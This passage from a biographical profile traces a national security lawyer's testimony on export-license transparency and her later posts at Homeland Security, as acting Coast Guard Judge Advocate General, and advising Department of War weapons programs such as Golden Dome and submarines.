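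Another proposal was that the government should explain its license decisions. Cinelli complained that agencies often cited only "national security" or "foreign policy", which does not help a company avoid the same mistake. Wolf's written answers in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *May 23 2024 Hearing Transcript* (2024) lend her some support. He noted that the EAR do not define the presumptions of approval and denial, and said that people who disliked a license decision should usually try to change the published policy behind it. That is easier if they know the reasons for the decision. BIS processed 41,446 license applications in fiscal year 2021, so explaining every decision would be a large task. It could start with the denials, though some explanations would have to leave out intelligence.

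Cinelli also warned that BIS might soon need clearer instructions from Congress. The Supreme Court was then considering whether to end *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The court ended it in June 2024. The ruling probably affects BIS less than she feared, because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from that act's provisions on judicial review.

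She mentions AI only once in her three written testimonies, as an example of why a single control list would need consistent terms. She wrote that the government had no single definition of AI in 2024. Congress had supplied one outline, while Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office used their own definitions. She thought a common baseline would reduce confusion.

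A common definition of AI would help a company that deals with several agencies, but it would do less for export controls. BIS restricted AI chips by their technical performance, so an exporter could classify a chip without deciding what counts as AI. Controls on AI software or models would depend more on the definition, and Cinelli did not propose one. None of the three written testimonies discusses AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.

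## What has she done in government since March 2025?

Cinelli became a Deputy General Counsel at the Department of Homeland Security in March 2025. Later that year she also became acting head of legal services at the Coast Guard, which is part of the department. She then advised the Commandant, the Coast Guard's top officer, and by July 17, 2026, she was at the Department of War. Her official biography from the Department of War Office of General Counsel lists these jobs in this order, but March 2025 is the only date it gives for them. The other dates come from Coast Guard personnel messages and a staff roster. There appears to be no independent reporting on her work in government, so the biography is the only source for what she achieved there.

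### Deputy General Counsel at Homeland Security

According to the Department of Homeland Security's page *Office of the General Counsel*, archived in 2016, the office had more than 1,800 lawyers, and the General Counsel was ultimately responsible for all of the department's legal determinations. A deputy advises within that structure, so the department's decisions during Cinelli's time there are not evidence of her own views.

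Her portfolio included CFIUS, on which Homeland Security has a seat. She advised the Secretary directly on foreign investment and on whether mitigation measures were legal. In private practice she had advised companies on similar measures. CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a national security risk that results from the deal. For example, if a foreign buyer wanted to acquire a company that makes airport sensors, the department might ask the buyer to keep the design files in the United States. A government lawyer would have to check that this condition addressed a risk created by the sale. The condition would be harder to justify if the files had been just as exposed under the American owner.

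Federal ethics rules generally bar new officials for a year from working on matters involving a recent employer or client, unless their agency authorizes it. Cinelli came from a firm with a CFIUS practice, but her biography does not mention any matters she had to avoid.

She also worked on the committee informally called Team Telecom, which reviews foreign stakes in US telecommunications. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Homeland Security and War are the other members. When a company with foreign owners applies for certain licenses from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the FCC can refer the application to the committee. The committee asks who controls the company, what equipment it uses and who could get access to its customers' communications. It has 120 days for a first review and can take another 90 if the case is difficult. It then advises the FCC to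 grant the license, grant it with conditions or refuse it, and the FCC decides.

The committee can also review existing licenses, so a company may lose permission it has held for years. In 2021, for example, the FCC revoked China Telecom's authority to provide service in the United States after the agencies recommended the revocation.

Team Telecom also reviews submarine cables, which carry most data between continents, because a company needs an FCC license to land one in the United States. In 2020 it advised the FCC to refuse a direct link to Hong Kong on a cable backed by Google and Facebook, and the companies dropped the link. Both cases came before Cinelli joined the government. The FCC tightened its cable rules in August 2025, when she was in office, but there is no evidence that she contributed.

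The biography lists "unmanned systems" but doesn't specify whether she worked on Homeland Security's own drones or its defenses against other people's drones. A 2018 law lets the department detect and disable drones that threaten certain sites. Without that law, jamming a drone's radio link or seizing the aircraft could be a crime.

The last major item is the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress created in 2018 to deal with supply chain risks in the information technology the government buys. Its members come from Homeland Security, Defense, Justice, Commerce, the intelligence agencies and other agencies. If they conclude that a foreign government could use a company's software to spy on federal agencies, they can recommend an order that bars agencies from buying it or requires them to remove it. The company normally receives notice and has 30 days to respond. The Secretary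 of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, while the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own organizations. The company can challenge an order in court, so the department's lawyers need a record that can support the order there.

This work was less familiar to an export control lawyer because the council's orders restrict what the government may buy from a foreign company, whereas the BIS Entity List restricts what Americans may send to one. But both require officials to trace owners and suppliers, which Cinelli had done for clients in due diligence.

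### Acting Judge Advocate General of the Coast Guard

The Coast Guard is both an armed force and a law enforcement agency. Its Judge Advocate General and Chief Counsel runs its legal service and has duties in military justice, the system that tries service members for crimes. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Practice of Law in the Coast Guard* (2025) indicates that a rear admiral normally holds the post. Rear Admiral Richard E. Batson took over the post in June 2023, according to the Coast Guard's *Rear Admiral Richard E. Batson*.

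On May 22, 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard announced its senior assignments for the year in *ALCOAST 235/25* (2025). It listed the Judge Advocate General as "RDML/TBD", meaning that it planned to appoint a rear admiral but had not named one. Batson may still have been serving that day, since the assignments were for the whole year. The message also listed 14 admirals' posts that the service was abolishing, merging or downgrading, and Judge Advocate General was not among them.

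By November 4, the plan had changed. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 446/25* (2025) lists "Ms. G.M. Cinelli (Acting)", so she probably started between the two messages, while keeping her job at Homeland Security.

Other senior legal posts were empty too. In May the deputy was Calvin Lederer, a civilian. He had been an Army lawyer for 29 years and held the deputy post from 2002 to 2025, according to Just Security's *Calvin Lederer*. As of November, the Coast Guard had not named a deputy or a chief prosecutor. Of the three people the May message named to senior legal posts, only the civilian in charge of acquisition and litigation was still on the list. Cinelli's biographies mention no earlier work in military justice, so losing an experienced deputy mattered more than it would have under a career military lawyer.

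A civilian could take the post because the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, then required only that the Secretary of Homeland Security designate an official. Congress changed this on December 18, 2025, by adding a section to the U.S. Code titled *Judge Advocate General; Deputy Judge Advocate General*. Under that section, the President appoints the Judge Advocate General, with the Senate's consent, from the Coast Guard's judge advocates, its uniformed lawyers. The appointee must have at least eight years of experience in legal duties as a commissioned officer and can serve a term of up to four years.

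The section also determines who may act in the office. If the office is vacant, the deputy takes over. The deputy must be a career civilian executive with the same eight years of experience as an officer. If both posts are vacant, as they were in November 2025, the Commandant must choose a qualified judge advocate in uniform. The Commandant had 30 days to comply, until January 17, 2026.

Cinelli does not appear to meet these conditions. She was a civilian, and her biographies describe her Navy service as intelligence work. The law would probably have prevented her from continuing as acting Judge Advocate General after mid-January, but no source says she left because of it. She may have left earlier, since her biography says only that she completed the appointment. *CGAA of 2025 Section by Section NDAA FINAL*, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the legislation,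 describes the change as codifying the office's appointment, duties and process for filling vacancies, without mentioning her.

The new section also forbids anyone at Homeland Security to interfere with the Judge Advocate General's independent legal advice to the Commandant. Cinelli had been both the Commandant's chief lawyer and a deputy to the department's General Counsel. Holding both jobs could have helped when the Coast Guard needed quick approval from the department, for example to buy ships. But if the Commandant and the department disagreed about the law, she would have been working for both sides. There is no public evidence that such a disagreement arose while she was there.

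### Her work at the Coast Guard

Cinelli oversaw about 500 lawyers and "judge advocate generals", according to her biography from the Department of War Office of General Counsel. The figure follows the account of her Coast Guard work and probably refers to that service, though the biography does not state this. "Judge advocate generals" must mean judge advocates, because the Coast Guard has only one Judge Advocate General.

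She advised the Coast Guard's leaders on law enforcement, search and rescue, intelligence, purchasing and operations abroad. She also advised on Force Design 2028, the reorganization that led to cuts in admirals' posts. By November 2025 the reorganized Coast Guard had separate offices for buying aircraft, ships and other equipment.

The most specific achievement in her biography concerns the Arctic Security Cutter, a planned class of icebreakers for patrols in the far north. The biography calls her a "key member" of the group that drew up the program's acquisition strategy. An acquisition strategy sets out how the government will buy something, including how many builders it will use, what kind of contract it will offer and how it will divide the risk of delay.

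Federal law bars the Coast Guard from having its vessels built abroad unless the President decides that national security requires an exception. In October 2025 the President authorized foreign yards to build up to four of the cutters because Finland, which has long experience with icebreakers, could deliver them sooner. Cinelli may have worked on that exception, but the biography does not specify which part of the strategy she worked on, and no other source connects her with the program.

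According to the biography, she also helped develop the legal strategy for "cases of first impression", meaning cases that raise questions no court has yet decided. The biography names none of these cases, so there is no way to judge this claim.

After serving as acting Judge Advocate General, she became a senior adviser to the Commandant and stayed on the leadership team until she moved to the Department of War. The biography gives no dates or duties for the adviser role and does not make clear whether she was still a Deputy General Counsel at Homeland Security at the time.

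### Lawyer for the direct-reporting weapons programs

Cinelli was still on the Coast Guard's list on November 4, 2025, and was on the roster of the Department of War's Office of General Counsel by July 17, 2026, so she started there between those dates. Her outdated Federalist Society biography still placed her at Homeland Security in June 2026, but this isn't evidence that she started after that, because the society gets most biographies from their subjects and does not edit them.

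Her title includes "DRPM", which news reports in 2025 spelled out as "direct reporting program manager". The manager of a large weapons program normally works within the Army, Navy or Air Force and reports through that service's acquisition officials. A direct reporting manager of this kind reports straight to the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-highest official. Sherman (2025), in *Guetlein given direct line to deputy secretary*, reported in July that General Michael Guetlein had received such a post for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system for the United States.

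Submarines came next. LaGrone (2025), in *Pentagon Wants 3-Star Sub Czar to Lead All New Construction Programs*, described an August memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth that planned a four-year post for a three-star officer, who would take over the Navy's submarine program offices and oversee the purchase of all nuclear submarines. A defense official said there would be three direct reporting managers, with the third in charge of the Sentinel intercontinental missile. Cinelli's broader portfolio covers submarines, Golden Dome, unmanned vehicles, defenses against drones, and "critical weapons systems", which may include Sentinel.

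Her job probably exists because of the new reporting line. The Department of War's *DoW General Counsel* describes an office that advises most of the department but not the military services, which have their own lawyers. Once a submarine program reports to the Deputy Secretary, its manager needs advice from the central office. Most of the other deputies on the roster cover a subject, such as budget law or international affairs, and one already handles acquisition and logistics. Cinelli instead advises a group of programs on whatever legal questions they raise.

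Those questions include contracts, trade, supply chains and the industrial base. For example, if only one company can make a sensor for Golden Dome, the program's lawyers must decide whether the department can buy it without competition. If the company uses a foreign supplier, they may also have to check the rules on foreign parts and on sending designs abroad. Cinelli supervises this daily advice to the program leaders. Her listed duties do not include CFIUS, where in 2021 she wanted Defense to have a larger role.

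Taking programs out of the services also makes it less clear who has authority over them. Under the August memo, the submarine manager had to coordinate with the Secretary of the Navy and the department's acquisition chief, and write requirements for new submarines with the Navy's top officer. The office that supports the shipbuilding industry was to answer partly to the new manager and partly to an assistant secretary of the Navy. Before anyone signs a large contract, a lawyer may need to determine which of these officials can approve it and whose budget can pay for it.

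The case for the change was that the old arrangement had produced too few submarines. In August 2025 shipyards were delivering about 1.3 Virginia-class attack submarines a year, and the Navy needed 2.3 to meet its commitment to Australia. The first of the new Columbia-class missile submarines was up to two years late, largely because of supplier problems. A shorter reporting line does not by itself give suppliers more workers or machines, but Bryan Clark, a naval analyst, told LaGrone that the move could help because nobody seemed accountable for the billions already spent on the industry.

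Submarines are also the part of the portfolio closest to Cinelli's earlier work. She studied Soviet submarines and the defense industry while in the Naval Reserve, and the plan to supply Australia with three to five Virginia-class boats depends on sharing controlled technology. In 2024 the State Department exempted much of the defense trade among Australia, Britain and the United States from licensing but left out some sensitive technologies, so the program's lawyers still have to check what technology can be shared.
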